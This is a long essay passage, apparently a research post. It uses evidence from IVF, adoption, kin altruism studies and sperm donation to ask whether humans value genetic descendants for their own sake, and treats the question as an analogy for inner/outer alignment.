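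Some women want to experience pregnancy and birth, and IVF provides both. In surrogacy another woman carries the child, yet people who can't carry a pregnancy themselves paid $30,000 to $120,000 for it in the United States in the mid-2000s, according to Harvard Magazine. Surrogates make up only a small share of British patients, less than 1%, so demand for surrogacy doesn't show that the typical patient would be content to skip the pregnancy. The psychiatric prescriptions of the Swedish women's partners are more informative, since most of the partners were men who would not have carried the pregnancy, although living with someone in distress may have affected them too.

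Social standing is the hardest motive to rule out. Where people pity or look down on childless women, a couple might go through IVF largely to satisfy parents and neighbors. This seems less likely to be the main reason in the countries with the best data. The older childless Americans in the Pew survey seldom reported feeling much pressure to have children, and having a baby with donor sperm is not a conventional way for a single woman to gain social standing. But few studies of treatment come from places where childlessness is heavily stigmatized, and the motives there could be quite different.

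### Which desires the demand supports

The demand for IVF is strong evidence that people want something closer to copying their genes than sex is. It also suggests that they want more than babies to care for, because people who wanted only that could look after a relative's or neighbor's baby for free. It best supports a desire for children of their own to raise as parents.

Demand for fertility treatment doesn't show whether people need their children to be genetically related to them. In Britain, 81% of IVF births come from the patient's own eggs and her partner's sperm. We would expect this if people cared about the genetic link, but it is also the standard treatment for couples whose eggs and sperm are usable, and it spares them the expense of a donor.

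One reply to *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* is that birth rates are below replacement in many of the groups concerned, and that in evolutionary terms an average of slightly under two children per woman differs from zero only in how long extinction takes. This is a fair point about a whole population whose birth rate never recovers, but it is less convincing about individuals, because selection works on shares of the gene pool. In a country where women average 1.6 children, a couple who have two through IVF increase their genes' share, which they would not do by remaining childless.

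The better objection is that someone who wanted only gene copies would consider options that infertile couples seem to ignore, such as helping a sister have more children. Two extra nieces or nephews would count for as much as one child of one's own. If a woman of 43 has a small chance of success with treatment, giving a fertile younger sister the money she would have spent on it, and the much larger amount she would have spent on raising a child, could easily be the better investment. Hardly anyone seems to do this, presumably because they want a child of their own.

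## The preference for genetically related children

Standard IVF uses a couple's own eggs and sperm, so most patients who have a baby get a genetically related one whether or not they care about genetic relatedness. To learn whether they care, we have to look at which alternatives they would accept and what they would give up to have a related child instead.

### What fertility patients say they want

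Hendriks, Peeraer and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of genetic parenthood for infertile men and women*, sent questionnaires to both partners in 201 heterosexual couples who had just had a first appointment at one of two Belgian clinics. About half of the partners replied, 104 women and 91 men. One question was how important it was to them that a child be genetically their own.

| Answer | Women | Men |
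|---|---|---|
| Crucial: they want only a genetic child | 30% | 42% |
| Important: they don't think they would want any other child | 32% | 31% |
| Preferable: they would consider another child if necessary | 36% | 26% |
| Not important | 3% | 1% |

The 98% of respondents who gave one of the first three answers all preferred a genetic child. But this group includes both the third of respondents who wanted no other kind and nearly as many who would consider another kind if they had to. Nearly all respondents also still assumed that they could have a genetic child, so ruling out the alternatives had no consequences for them yet. Women who had reason to doubt that they could have one cared less about the genetic link, but there were only about five of them.

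Respondents also rated 30 possible reasons for wanting a genetic child, which the researchers grouped and scored from 0 to 10. The top group, experiencing a natural process, scored 6.1 and included conceiving through sex and having a child who represents the union of the two partners. Avoiding legal uncertainty and interference from a donor or birth parent scored 4.4, and protecting the couple's relationship scored 4.3. Passing on one's genes scored 3.5, close to "slightly important", and even that group included wanting to recognize oneself in the child and wanting to know that one is fertile. Avoiding social stigma came last, at 1.0.

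These scores suggest that few patients think of themselves as spreading their genes. They are weaker evidence about whether patients value the genetic link, because people often can't give a reason for something they want for its own sake.

Both men and women cared more about their partner being a genetic parent than about being one themselves. For example, 51% of men said it was crucial that the child be genetically their partner's, compared with 42% who said this about themselves. Politeness may explain some of this difference. But a man who wanted only copies of his own genes would have no direct reason to care whether the other half of the child's genes came from his partner or from an egg donor. The answers fit better with a wish for a child who belongs to both partners.

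### What patients would trade

Stating a preference is easier than paying for it. *The relative importance of genetic parenthood* (2019) reports an experiment in which 173 Dutch and Belgian patients with severe infertility chose between imaginary treatments. The treatments differed in cost, pregnancy rate, risks to the mother and child, whether they cured the infertility, and whether they led to genetic parenthood. Genetic parenthood had no detectable effect on the patients' choices. According to the researchers' estimates, patients would give it up in return for any one of the following:

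- a saving of €3,500
- an 18% increase in the pregnancy rate
- a 3.6% reduction in the risk to the child's health
- a 2.7% reduction in the mother's risk of cancer

These amounts are strikingly low, though the exact figures can't be very reliable if the overall effect was too small to detect. The Swedish study estimated that couples would pay up to about $16,700 for a 40% chance of a child, several times what these patients would pay for the child to be genetically theirs. The two figures come from different countries and methods, but together they suggest that patients want a child much more than they want the genetic link.

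Nearly everyone prefers a genetic child, yet the preference has little effect on choices, possibly because the two studies asked different people. Patients with severe infertility have had more time to get used to the idea of a donor, and some may have given up on a genetic child. The preference could also be nearly universal but weak, just as almost everyone would rather have a hotel room with a view but many would give it up for a modest discount. The choices were also hypothetical, however, and people would probably give up a genetic link more easily on a questionnaire than in a clinic.

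Duthie, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Priorities for family building among patients and partners seeking treatment for infertility*, asked 59 couples near Milwaukee who were about to see a specialist to rank ten goals. Most women put becoming a parent "one way or another" among their top three. Men were divided, with at least a quarter putting it in their top three and at least a quarter in their bottom three. In 59% of couples the man cared more than the woman about the child having his genes, while in 22% the woman cared more. Men also tended to rank the child having the woman's genes higher than their partners did.

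A sex difference would make evolutionary sense. Until doctors began transferring donated eggs in the 1980s, any baby a woman gave birth to was genetically hers, whereas a man could unknowingly raise another man's child. Selection for caring about the genetic link would therefore have been stronger in men. But this doesn't explain why men would care more than women about the woman's genetic link to the child. In the Belgian survey, the difference between men and women disappeared once the researchers adjusted for education, because patients without a degree cared more about the link and fewer of the men had degrees.

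### People who are not patients

Fertility patients are a selected group, because people who care intensely about having a genetic child have more reason to go to a clinic than people who would be equally happy with an adopted child. This selection can matter a lot. *Fertility preservation decision making amongst Australian transgender and non-binary adults* reports a survey in which 71% of those who had stored eggs or sperm considered genetic relatedness important, compared with 31% of those who had not.

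The difference seems to be smaller among Americans in general. Gurmankin and coauthors surveyed members of the public, pregnant couples and people enrolling in an IVF program, and found that the IVF patients placed the most importance on having genetically related children. Hendriks and colleagues report the scores as 4.1 out of 5 for infertile couples and 3.6 for the public. They also cite older surveys in which 78% of Canadians but only 35% of Swedes considered a genetic tie between parents and children important. The surveys were about ten years apart and may have worded the question differently, which could explain part of the gap. If much of the gap is real, culture strongly influences the preference.

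Answers to a related question in China support the same conclusion. *Attitudes toward posthumous assisted reproduction in China* found that 54% of the public and 44% of IVF patients agreed that adopted children can carry on the family line, so they accepted that a family can continue through people who share none of its genes. A person who cares about the family line in this sense values something that used to go along with genetic success, like the nobleman who would be content with an adopted heir.

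Young Americans are open to adoption, at least in theory. *U.S. young adults' family-building intentions in the event of infertility* (Place, Horowitz et al., 2025) asked 962 students at a Midwestern university what they would be likely to do if they turned out to be infertile, and let them choose more than one option.

| Option | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Private adoption within the US | 69% | 48% |
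| Adoption from foster care | 59% | 47% |
| IVF | 51% | 33% |
| International adoption | 51% | 29% |
| Surrogacy with their own egg or sperm | 33% | 24% |
| Having no children | 24% | 24% |
| Surrogacy with a donor's egg or sperm | 10% | 10% |

The students were about 21, and most had never tried to have a child, so their stated preference for adoption over IVF may not show what infertile couples would choose. Nearly half also thought that a cycle of IVF was the most expensive of five options, although it usually costs less than a private adoption. Some may have chosen adoption because they thought it was cheaper, and others because it seemed the kinder answer.

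The table also contains a hint that genes matter. Three times as many students would use a surrogate with their own egg or sperm as would use one with a donor's. Since the surrogate carries the baby in both cases, pregnancy can't explain the preference.

### Adoption and donors as alternatives

*Adoption-related Behaviors Among Women Aged 18–44 in the United States* (Ugwu and Nugent, 2018) reports that nearly four in ten women had considered adopting a child but only 0.7% had done so. Even among women with fertility problems, about half had never considered it. A researcher quoted by the University of Nebraska–Lincoln (2013) described adoption as a "last resort" for the women he studied. Of these women, 12% were actively considering it and 52% had considered it in the past. Women who had sought medical treatment and women to whom motherhood was most important were the most likely to be considering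 it.

The low number of adoptions is a poor measure of how much people care about genes, because adoption is expensive and few babies are available. Place and colleagues put the cost of adopting an American infant at $20,000 to $45,000, compared with $12,400 to $25,000 for a cycle of IVF. Americans completed about 20,000 private and 1,600 international adoptions in 2020, while about 100,000 American babies are now born through IVF each year, so if every couple who had a baby through IVF had tried to adopt one instead, most would have failed.

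Adoption from foster care is much cheaper, at about $2,600 at most, and more common, with nearly 58,000 cases in 2020. But many of the children are no longer babies, and many have been neglected or abused. A couple who choose IVF over adopting from foster care may want a newborn, a pregnancy or a child without that history, and might not object to raising an unrelated child.

Donor eggs and sperm offer a cleaner comparison. A woman who uses a donor's egg still goes through pregnancy and birth, still has a newborn, and is normally the legal mother, so the main thing she loses is the genetic link. Donors are also most useful to patients with the worst odds of conceiving, such as women in their forties. According to *Genes versus children*, many couples with poor prospects go through repeated failed treatment cycles in the hope of a genetic child, without considering options that might be more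 likely to succeed.

Here people seem to accept a lot of expense and discomfort, and a lower chance of having any child at all, for the sake of the genetic link. But some may not realize they are making this trade. Hendriks and colleagues write that clinicians assume all couples prefer genetic parenthood and therefore treat donation as a last resort, and donors are scarce. So a woman may try again with her own eggs because her doctor suggests that next. A better test would be to tell patients at the first appointment their chances with and without a donor, offer both options at the same price and see which they choose.

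Men who become single fathers through surrogacy make a more deliberate choice, and some of their reasons concern security. *Single fathers’ experiences of using egg donation and surrogacy* quotes a father who wanted the child "to be mine". Another was more comfortable using a separate egg donor, because the surrogate would then be growing his baby rather than giving him hers. His genetic link to the child was the same either way, but for him a separate donor meant that no one else involved in the birth had a rival claim.

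### How parents treat the children they have

If people valued the genetic link strongly, we might expect them to treat related and unrelated children differently, and men do seem to treat their stepchildren differently. In *Paternal Care by Genetic Fathers and Stepfathers* (1999), the anthropologists Kermyt Anderson, Hillard Kaplan and Jane Lancaster found that men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, generally invested more in their genetic children than in their stepchildren. They looked at whether the children went to college, whether the men helped pay for it, how much the men currently spent on them and how much time the men spent with the younger ones.

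Anderson and colleagues also found that men invested more in the children of a current partner than in those of a former partner, and concluded that fathers' care is partly a way of maintaining a relationship with the mother. This makes the comparison between stepchildren and genetic children difficult to interpret. A stepfather usually meets the child after infancy, through a relationship he entered for other reasons, and the child often has another father. Any of these could reduce his investment even if he didn't care whether the child was genetically his.

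Adoptive parents have no genetic link either, but they set out to become the child's parents. *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents* (2007), by the sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell, used a national survey of young American schoolchildren to compare how much different types of family invested in their children. Families with two adoptive parents invested the most, partly because they were richer and better educated. With income and education held equal, they invested about as much as families with two genetic parents and still more than most others, including stepfamilies.

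People who adopt may be unusually devoted parents, especially since agencies screen them, so comparing them with other parents could hide a preference for genetic children. Kyle Gibson avoided this problem in *Differential Parental Investment in Families with Both Adopted and Genetic Children* (2009) by comparing children who had the same parents. These parents gave more to their adopted children, particularly for education. The adopted children also had more trouble with the law, drugs and mental health, and Gibson attributes the extra help to their greater need.

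That explanation is reasonable, but it conflicts with the view that parents weigh their help by relatedness. Under Hamilton's rule, an unrelated child's need has no weight, however great it is. Parents who give more to the child in greater difficulty behave as if both children were genetically their own.

These studies cover only people who had already agreed to raise an unrelated child, so they don't show how people who would have refused to adopt would behave if they ended up raising one. For people who do adopt, the studies suggest that the genetic link matters much less after adoption than before it.

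### Enduring pain for relatives

Parents have many reasons to care for their children, so the effect of genetic relatedness is hard to isolate. Experiments with other relatives can vary relatedness while keeping the favor the same. Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007), in *Kinship and altruism*, asked volunteers to sit against a wall with no chair and their thighs horizontal. The position becomes painful, particularly after about 100 seconds. The longer volunteers held it, the more money went to a person the researchers had named beforehand. On different days, this person was the volunteer, a parent or sibling, a relative such as an aunt or grandparent, or a cousin.

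In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students earned 40 pence for every 20 seconds they held the position. They held it longest for themselves, less long for parents and siblings, and less long again for relatives such as aunts. They held it at least as long for cousins as for aunts, although cousins are half as closely related, and the men held it longer for cousins. The second experiment, with 40 London students, added a best friend and a children's charity as recipients. Effort again tended to rise with relatedness, but the students held the position about as long for a parent or sibling as for themselves. *Kinship and altruism* reports that Zulu participants in South Africa also did more for closer relatives, though the relationship was not perfectly linear.

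This is some of the best evidence that people care about relatives roughly as selection would favor. The volunteers accepted real pain, the recipients did not live with them, and the researchers found that neither expected favors in return nor sexual attraction could explain the results. But the experiment doesn't show whether the volunteers were responding to relatedness itself. A brother is also someone they grew up with, probably love, and are culturally expected to help. Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Going That Extra Mile*, tried to separate relatedness from emotional closeness by studying travel, and found that people go further to see close relatives than distant ones. But people know who their relatives are, so a learned sense of duty could explain the travel as easily as an evolved concern for relatives' genes.

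To separate these explanations, we would want relatives who don't seem like relatives, and strangers who do.

### What the mind uses to recognize kin

In *The Architecture of Human Kin Detection* (2007), the psychologists Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed that the mind unconsciously estimates how closely related we are to each familiar person, using cues that went along with relatedness in the past. They studied siblings and found two such cues. One is seeing one's own mother care for the sibling as a newborn. Only the older child can see this, so a younger child must rely on the second cue, the number of years the two lived together while growing up.

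The cues predicted how much people helped their siblings and how much the thought of sex with a sibling disgusted them. A single estimate of relatedness would be useful for both, since selection favors helping close relatives and not having children with them.

*Does Morality Have a Biological Basis?* (2003), an earlier study by the same three researchers, is more important for our question. It found that people who had lived longer with a sibling of the opposite sex were more strongly opposed to incest between siblings, even if the sibling was unrelated to them. Once the researchers controlled for the years spent living together, people's beliefs about whether they were related made no further difference. In this case, at least, people seem to respond to the cue of living together whether or not they know it is misleading.

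Long-tailed tits make a similar mistake when they feed strangers whose calls sound familiar. Humans, unlike the birds, can find out about the mistake, but their feelings stay the same when they do.

We should be careful about extending these results to parents, because a feeling about incest between siblings is very different from love for a child. But parents have comparable cues. A mother knows she gave birth, a father knows about his relationship with the mother, and both live with the child from the beginning. Adopting a baby also provides this last cue, while a stepchild who arrives at age seven provides much less of it. This may partly explain why adoptive parents and stepfathers behave so differently even though neither has a genetic link to the child.

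### Cases where genes and parenthood come apart

Reproductive technology can produce combinations of genetic relatedness and parenthood that our ancestors rarely or never encountered. The table shows how closely related various children would be to the person who raised them.

| Source of the child's genes | Relatedness to the person raising the child |
|---|---|
| The person's own egg or sperm | 1/2 |
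| Sperm from a man's identical twin | 1/2 |
| An embryo that the person's parents had stored | 1/2 |
| Sperm from a man's ordinary brother | 1/4 |
| An embryo that an aunt and uncle had stored | 1/8 |
| Unrelated donors | 0 |

Someone who valued shared genes as such would be equally happy with any of the first three and would prefer a brother's sperm to a stranger's.

In *If Marc is Suzanne's father*, Hens, Moormann and colleagues (2024) tested how people think about some of these cases. They recruited 450 English speakers online to read about Marc, who is infertile, and Maria, who has a baby called Suzanne with the help of a sperm donor. The donor was a stranger, Marc's younger brother or his identical twin. Participants then rated statements about who had reproduced, who was Suzanne's parent or whose child she was.

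Participants agreed less strongly that Marc was Suzanne's parent when the donor was his twin than when the donor was a stranger. If people thought of fatherhood in terms of shared genes, he should have seemed most like a father in the twin version, where Suzanne was as closely related to him as any child he could have conceived himself. Participants mostly regarded him as her father in all three versions, but they didn't think he had reproduced in any of them.

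Hens and colleagues suggest that participants expected a brother to be part of the child's life, which would make him more of a rival to Marc than an anonymous donor would be. They propose repeating the study with a friend or an adoptive brother as the donor. In an article for the Progress Educational Trust, the researchers also suggest that reproducing may mean begetting a child, as well as or even instead of passing on genes.

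The participants were judging someone else's family, so the study doesn't test whether an infertile man might still prefer his twin's sperm to a stranger's when having a child himself. It does show that the ordinary idea of having a child of one's own differs from the biological idea of relatedness. The difference would hardly ever have mattered to our ancestors, because a man was related to any child he fathered, and few men had an identical twin.

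BioEdge's *What's all the fuss about genetic parenthood* (2025) describes an article by the bioethicists Daniela Cutas and Anna Smajdor about a woman whose parents had stored embryos during their own IVF treatment. She could carry one of these embryos and give birth to her full sibling, who would be as closely related to her as a child from her own egg. She would also avoid the hormones and the operation to collect eggs. Cutas and Smajdor ask whether the exact genetic relationship matters if patients want a genetically related child. For most people it probably does. Many would find bearing their own brother or sister odd or disturbing, which suggests that they want a son or daughter and not simply a baby who shares half their genes.

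### Shared motherhood and embryo mix-ups

In reciprocal IVF, one woman in a couple provides the egg and the other carries the baby. For *Biogenetic Kinship in Families Formed via Reciprocal IVF*, Bower-Brown, Shaw and colleagues (2023) interviewed both mothers in 14 such families in Britain. The couples had chosen this complicated treatment even though insemination would have made one woman both the genetic and the birth mother. If the woman who gave birth had wanted mainly to pass on her genes, she would have used her own egg.

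Many of the women still considered genes important. One who had given birth described her child as "biologically not mine, even though I'm the birth mother". Others emphasized their blood flowing through the baby, or thought of genes as tiny and unimportant. One felt that her daughter's link to her partner was "biological connection enough". The women seem to have wanted each partner to have some physical connection to the child, and they were flexible about what kind. Bower-Brown and colleagues cite a separate study that found no difference between the two mothers in the quality of their relationships with their children.

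These couples agreed in advance to separate genes from pregnancy. When a clinic does this by accident, by mixing up embryos, the reactions are often much stronger. In California in 2019, two women gave birth to each other's genetic daughters. After DNA tests revealed the mistake, the couples exchanged the babies, who were then about four months old. In Georgia in 2023, a woman gave birth to a baby from another couple's embryo. She wanted to raise him even though she could see that he was not genetically hers, but the genetic parents sought custody, and she gave him up after five months.

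The Georgia case comes close to both of our tests. The birth mother wanted a child who offered the usual cues but wasn't genetically related to her. The genetic parents wanted a child whom neither of them had carried or met. So either the cues or the genetic relationship was enough to make someone want this particular baby. The California couples each had a baby they knew and a genetic child elsewhere, and they chose the genetic child. That choice is striking after four months of care. But each couple also knew that the other had a claim to the baby they were raising, and neither had to choose between a genetic child and no child.

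Courts sometimes treat the genetic link as valuable in itself. *In vitro fertilisation mix-ups and contested parenthood* describes a ruling by Singapore's Court of Appeal that parents can sue for "loss of genetic affinity" after a mix-up. The ruling is evidence that a society recognizes this as a loss, but society's view could cause parents' feelings as well as reflect them.

### A child of one's own

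Cues explain the love of existing children better than the wish for a genetic child. A child who hasn't been conceived provides no cues, so a couple who reject a donor must be relying on some idea of what would make a child theirs. For most people, that idea seems to include conceiving the child, having it with their partner, carrying it if possible, and raising it without a rival parent. In ordinary life, the genetic link comes with nearly all of these, and people have little reason to ask which of them they care about until one is missing.

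Culture clearly influences this idea. It helps determine whether an adopted son can continue the family line, and probably how many people think a genetic tie is important. It can also give people false beliefs. In the Belgian survey, about half of respondents thought they would need to be a child's genetic parent to fully experience its love or a special bond with it. The adoption studies offer little support for this belief. For these people the preference is at least partly instrumental, and it might weaken if they knew more about families like those in the studies.

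Some philosophers go further and argue that the preference is a mistake. *Postmenopausal Motherhood Reloaded* describes an argument by Neil Levy and Mianna Lotz that a couple who want a genetic child to express their love are confused, because the decision to raise a child together is what expresses that love. But people can value a genetic link for its own sake. Heidi Mertes, quoted in *Biogenetic ties and parent‐child relationships*, thinks the link is unnecessary for a good relationship but still sees some added value in a child who resembles its parents.

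It also seems unlikely that the preference is entirely learned. Selection would favor enduring more pain for closer relatives, and researchers found that people in two very different societies did this. Men have had good evolutionary reasons to care whether a child is theirs. A culture that emphasizes "blood" may therefore build on feelings people would have to some extent anyway. We can't tell how strong those feelings would be without the culture, since everyone who answers a survey has grown up with some idea of what a family is.

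Most people seem to want to raise a child of their own, and prefer that the child be genetically related to them. A third of patients say they want only a genetic child, and they are the best candidates for having partly internalized the objective. The typical patient's preference appears to be much weaker, since they would give it up for a few thousand euros or a better chance of pregnancy. Even the patients who insist on a genetic child usually want one from their own egg or sperm, with their own partner, in their own home, although helping a sibling raise two extra children would have passed on their genes just as well.

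## Chances to have more descendants that few people take

Sperm donation is a good objective-only test because a man can have far more biological children than he could raise, while other people do the work and pay the bills. Very few men donate. This is probably the strongest evidence that people have not internalized selection's objective, and one commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* thinks it is more telling than the use of condoms.

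### The size of the opportunity

A man with two children who has 200 more by donating sperm increases his number of children by 10,000%. For comparison, the commenter cites lactase persistence, the ability of adults to digest milk, which gave an advantage of about 5% and is among the clearest cases of strong recent selection in humans.

One of these percentages is a single man's gain, and the other is an average over everyone who carries a gene. We can compare them using an imaginary gene whose only effect is to turn one in every thousand male carriers into such a donor. A thousand male carriers would then have 2,200 children instead of 2,000, which is 10% more. Female carriers would gain nothing, so the average advantage would be 5%. A response from one male carrier in a thousand would therefore be enough to match the advantage of lactase persistence.

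A man could also persuade his relatives to donate. The commenter says this would add 5,000% for a brother or father and 2,500% for a cousin. The first number is right, because a brother's child counts half as much as one's own under Hamilton's rule. A cousin's child counts only an eighth as much, so the second number should be 1,250%.

The commenter adds that men who wanted to maximize their fitness would live as frugally as monks and spend their lifetime earnings on surrogates, or on paying women to use their sperm. If men did this, Mitsutoki Shigeta, a wealthy Japanese man who had 13 children through surrogates, would be an ordinary case, and his effort would seem modest.

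### What a donor can expect

Most sperm donors can't realistically expect to have hundreds of children. According to *Trends in egg, sperm and embryo donation 2020* (2022), a report by the HFEA, Britain's fertility regulator, clinics there should use one donor's sperm to create at most ten families. *The Morality of Sperm Donation*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, cites English records of 500 anonymous donors who had ten or more children each, with an average of about 12. It also quotes the director of Cryos, a Danish sperm bank that exports widely, who put the average for his donors at 25.

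Most men who apply to become sperm donors never do. *An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men* (Pacey, Pennings and colleagues, 2023) covers applicants to Cryos in Denmark and the United States, and HFEA's *Less than four in 100 men accepted to be sperm donors* summarizes the results. About 55% of the men withdrew, 17% had a health problem, genetic condition or infection that ruled them out, 12% failed a lifestyle questionnaire, and 11% had sperm quality that was too low.

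If the men who withdrew would have passed at the same rate as the rest, a determined applicant had about an 8 or 9% chance of passing. At 25 children for each man who passed, that is an average of roughly two extra children per determined applicant.

| Course of action | Extra children | Increase for a man with two |
|---|---|---|
| Applying to Cryos and never withdrawing | about 2 | about 100% |
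| Reaching the British limit, with one child per family | 10 | 500% |
| Being an average Cryos donor | 25 | 1,250% |
| The commenter's example | 200 | 10,000% |

So the commenter's figure is about a hundred times too high for a man who doesn't yet know whether a sperm bank would accept him. But even doubling one's number of children is a gain twenty times larger than the gain from lactase persistence.

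The number of men who could benefit is also limited. Donor sperm led to about 2,800 British births in 2019, while roughly 400,000 men in Britain reach adulthood each year. If all of them donated, they would average less than a hundredth of a child each. The opportunity is large only because so few men want it, so the 99.999% or so of men who the commenter claims are passing up gains of this size could not all make them.

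This doesn't successfully defend the idea that men want as many descendants as possible, because hardly anyone else donates, so the opportunity is real for each man. And if most men wanted genetic children for their own sake, they would compete for the few women who need donors, and sperm banks could charge them. Instead, the banks compensate donors. British donors receive £35, and more than half of the donors newly registered in Britain in 2020 had donated abroad, mostly in the United States and Denmark.

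### How many men donate, and why

About 400 men based in Britain register as new donors each year. At that rate, about one man in a thousand does so at some point in his life. If British clinics are as selective as Cryos, at least 10,000 men must apply each year, or about one in 40 over a lifetime. This rough estimate suggests that interest in donating is more common than the number of donors implies, even if many men lose interest within the first few appointments.

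Donating sperm is demanding. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* describes American banks that required weekly visits for six months to a year, blood tests, a family medical history going back generations, and two days without sex before each visit. Egg donation is harder still because it requires surgery, and a woman can have far fewer children this way. Yet about 1,500 women a year registered as egg donors in Britain in the late 2010s, nearly four times the number of British men who registered as sperm donors. Women receive £750, and some get cheaper fertility treatment for sharing their eggs. Clinics also need fewer sperm donors because each man donates many times. Still, if a desire to spread one's genes were the main motive, we would expect men to be much keener to donate than women.

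The HFEA concludes that most British donors want to help others, since the payment is small and sperm donors tend to live in affluent areas. In *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor*, Thirup, Skytte and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 Danish men whom Cryos had turned down. Most had hoped to help people who longed for a child, often because friends had struggled to conceive, but for nine of the 19, a primary motive was to pass on their genes.

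Some of the nine had nearly given up on having a family because of their age or lack of a partner. One man in his thirties did not want to be a parent but liked the idea of a biological heir who might come looking for him. A red-haired man felt a duty to keep the genes for red hair from disappearing. These men were willing to accept the objective without the proxy, as we would expect of people who have partly internalized it.

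The sample is tiny and very unrepresentative. Cryos received 3,031 applications in the year studied, and the researchers invited 188 rejected men, of whom 24 replied. Men who cared about their genes may have been more eager to talk about the rejection. Several also imagined meeting the child one day, so they may have wanted some kind of relationship as well as a genetic legacy. Even so, the interviews strongly suggest that some men want descendants they won't raise. Few men apply, though, and only a minority of applicants have this motive.

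### Donors with hundreds of children

A few men have had as many children as the commenter imagined. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* lists Bertold Wiesner, who probably fathered between 300 and 600 children through a British fertility clinic, and Ed Houben, a private donor who estimated his total at about 136 in 2015. In April 2023, a court in The Hague ordered a Dutch man who had fathered at least 550 children to stop donating to new parents. He had misled parents about how many children he had, and he had kept donating abroad and online after Dutch clinics barred him in 2017.

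A sperm donor who has many children didn't necessarily want that many. In December 2025, the BBC and other European broadcasters reported that at least 197 children had been born from one man's sperm, which a Danish sperm bank had supplied to clinics in 14 countries. The man had a mutation that can cause cancer, and the bank, not the donor, decided where his sperm went. The Brussels Times' *Another 53 children in Belgium conceived with sperm from Danish donor* (2026) reports that 39 Belgian women had children by another donor, although the legal limit is six. According to The Brussels Times' *Genetic issues and broken legal limits* (2026), he probably carried a disease-causing variant of a gene that helps to strengthen blood vessels, and the sperm bank Cryos had sent his sperm to 24 countries.

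Sperm donors are sometimes astonished by how many children they have. One American quoted in *The Morality of Sperm Donation* said his sperm bank had told him that five children would be a safe estimate. Another learned that he had 70. We can't count these men as fitness maximizers, because they expected only a few children or didn't know how many they would have.

The Dutch donor and Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, are better candidates. Longreads reports that Durov claims to have helped more than 100 couples conceive and has offered to pay for IVF for women who use his sperm. A fitness maximizer would also spend money to have more genetic children without raising them. But such men are rare enough to make international news.

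### Laws, reputations and risks

Readers of the original exchange suggested several reasons why a man who wants descendants might still not donate sperm. One reader warned that a man who donates privately may have to pay child support. Donating through a clinic largely removes that risk, but limits on the number of families per donor then restrict the number of children. These limits may become stricter. B.T.'s *Europæisk organisation anbefaler fælles grænse for børn per donor* (2026) reports that the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology now recommends a common European limit and a shared register of donors. Hole's *Sædbank-skandalen* (2026) reports that Norway is seeking an international limit after a Danish case involving 81 donors.

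Limits on sperm donation can explain why a law-abiding man doesn't have 200 children this way, but not why he doesn't have ten. They are also easy to evade. Voxeurop's *Inside the ‘Tinder for sperm’* describes an app, recently launched in the European Union, that asks new users whether they prefer IVF, insemination at home or intercourse. A man who badly wanted descendants would have little trouble finding women who wanted a donor.

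Donating sperm can also put off partners. A former donor quoted in *The Morality of Sperm Donation* says that more than one woman refused to date him because of it. This is a real drawback for a man who wants a wife and family, but it would matter much less to one who cared only about the number of his descendants, since 25 children by donation would more than make up for losing the two he might have had in a marriage. If a man turns down donation to protect his marriage, he values the marriage, or the children he would raise in it, more than additional copies of his genes.

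The "Pretty Good" post offered a different defense, that humanity might not survive if everyone devoted themselves to spreading their genes in this way. Selection within a population doesn't reward restraint for the good of the species, though the risk would be a good reason for a society to discourage the practice. The post also conceded that a few more men could donate without harm, and that men's lack of interest in doing so is a case of misalignment. Its reason for optimism was that people pursue reproduction moderately without trying to maximize it.

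### Fewer children with better prospects

Perhaps people have small families because they are good at maximizing fitness in the long run. On this view, parents who have two children and give them every advantage will end up with more descendants than parents who have six and can't support them. A reader commenting on the same post argued that in the past, a couple with eight surviving children might have seen them grow up half-starved and unskilled, fail to find mates and leave no descendants.

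A couple who have two children instead of four will end up with more grandchildren only if each child has more than twice as many children as he or she would have had in the larger family. In a rich country where nearly all children survive, it is hard to see how extra schooling or a larger inheritance could make that much difference.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested the idea using records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, whose descendants they followed over four generations. The descendants of people who had fewer children did better socially and economically, particularly if the family was already well off. But they did not have more children to make up for the small family, and the number of children a person had strongly predicted how many descendants that person had later.

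The study doesn't show what would have happened if the same parents had had more children, and the results might differ in a poor country or a society where sons divide up the family's land. Parents could also have wanted many descendants and been wrong about how to get them, but then we would expect parents of two to be dismayed by the Swedish findings and to start planning a third and fourth child. Most would probably be pleased to hear that their grandchildren were likely to do well. They seem to value their children's flourishing for its own sake.

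The argument that parents must choose between having more children and investing more in each doesn't apply to sperm donation. A donor can have more descendants without taking time or money from the children he raises, and the people who raise his other children wanted them enough to go to considerable trouble.

### Whether some people maximize fitness

The boldest reply to this evidence is that some people do maximize their fitness. Shoshannah Tekofsky, who knew people who planned their lives around their offspring, made this argument in a forum post now titled *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*. She pointed to people who choose partners for their health and likely parenting ability, or who reject careers that would interfere with having a family.

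Tekofsky also revised Soares's thought experiment about giving up the enjoyment of art. She suspected that people refuse his offer because it involves alarming brain surgery by someone they have no reason to trust. In her version, a genie has found you the perfect mate, who will die if exposed to fine art. She thinks most single people would want to meet this person. That seems plausible, but they would be giving up art for love, which is also a proxy. She also imagines a pill that makes you crave exactly the foods that are good for you. One reader said he would gladly take it to lose weight and live longer, and that he hadn't thought about having more children.

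The discussion then turned to fertility doctors who had secretly used their own sperm to treat patients. Tekofsky thought at least one of them might be a maximizer whose success was limited by what he could get away with. Gwern Branwen replied that the doctors he had read about had made remarkably little effort. None had bribed or even lobbied colleagues to use his sperm, and none seemed to have spent any of his wealth on having more children, although a doctor with a few million dollars could have paid for a dozen surrogates. Incompetence can't explain why they didn't hire surrogates, since that only required money.

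Tekofsky had assumed that surrogacy was illegal almost everywhere, and this reply helped change her mind. She marked the post as deprecated and explained that she had been using "optimizer" in its everyday sense, in which a student who studies all week and sees a partner one evening is optimizing for grades. Her critics meant something stricter. One described an optimizer as a mind that keeps searching, creatively and without limit, for new ways to get more of what it wants. By that standard, people who would happily have another child but never look for unusual ways to have more descendants are not optimizing for descendants.

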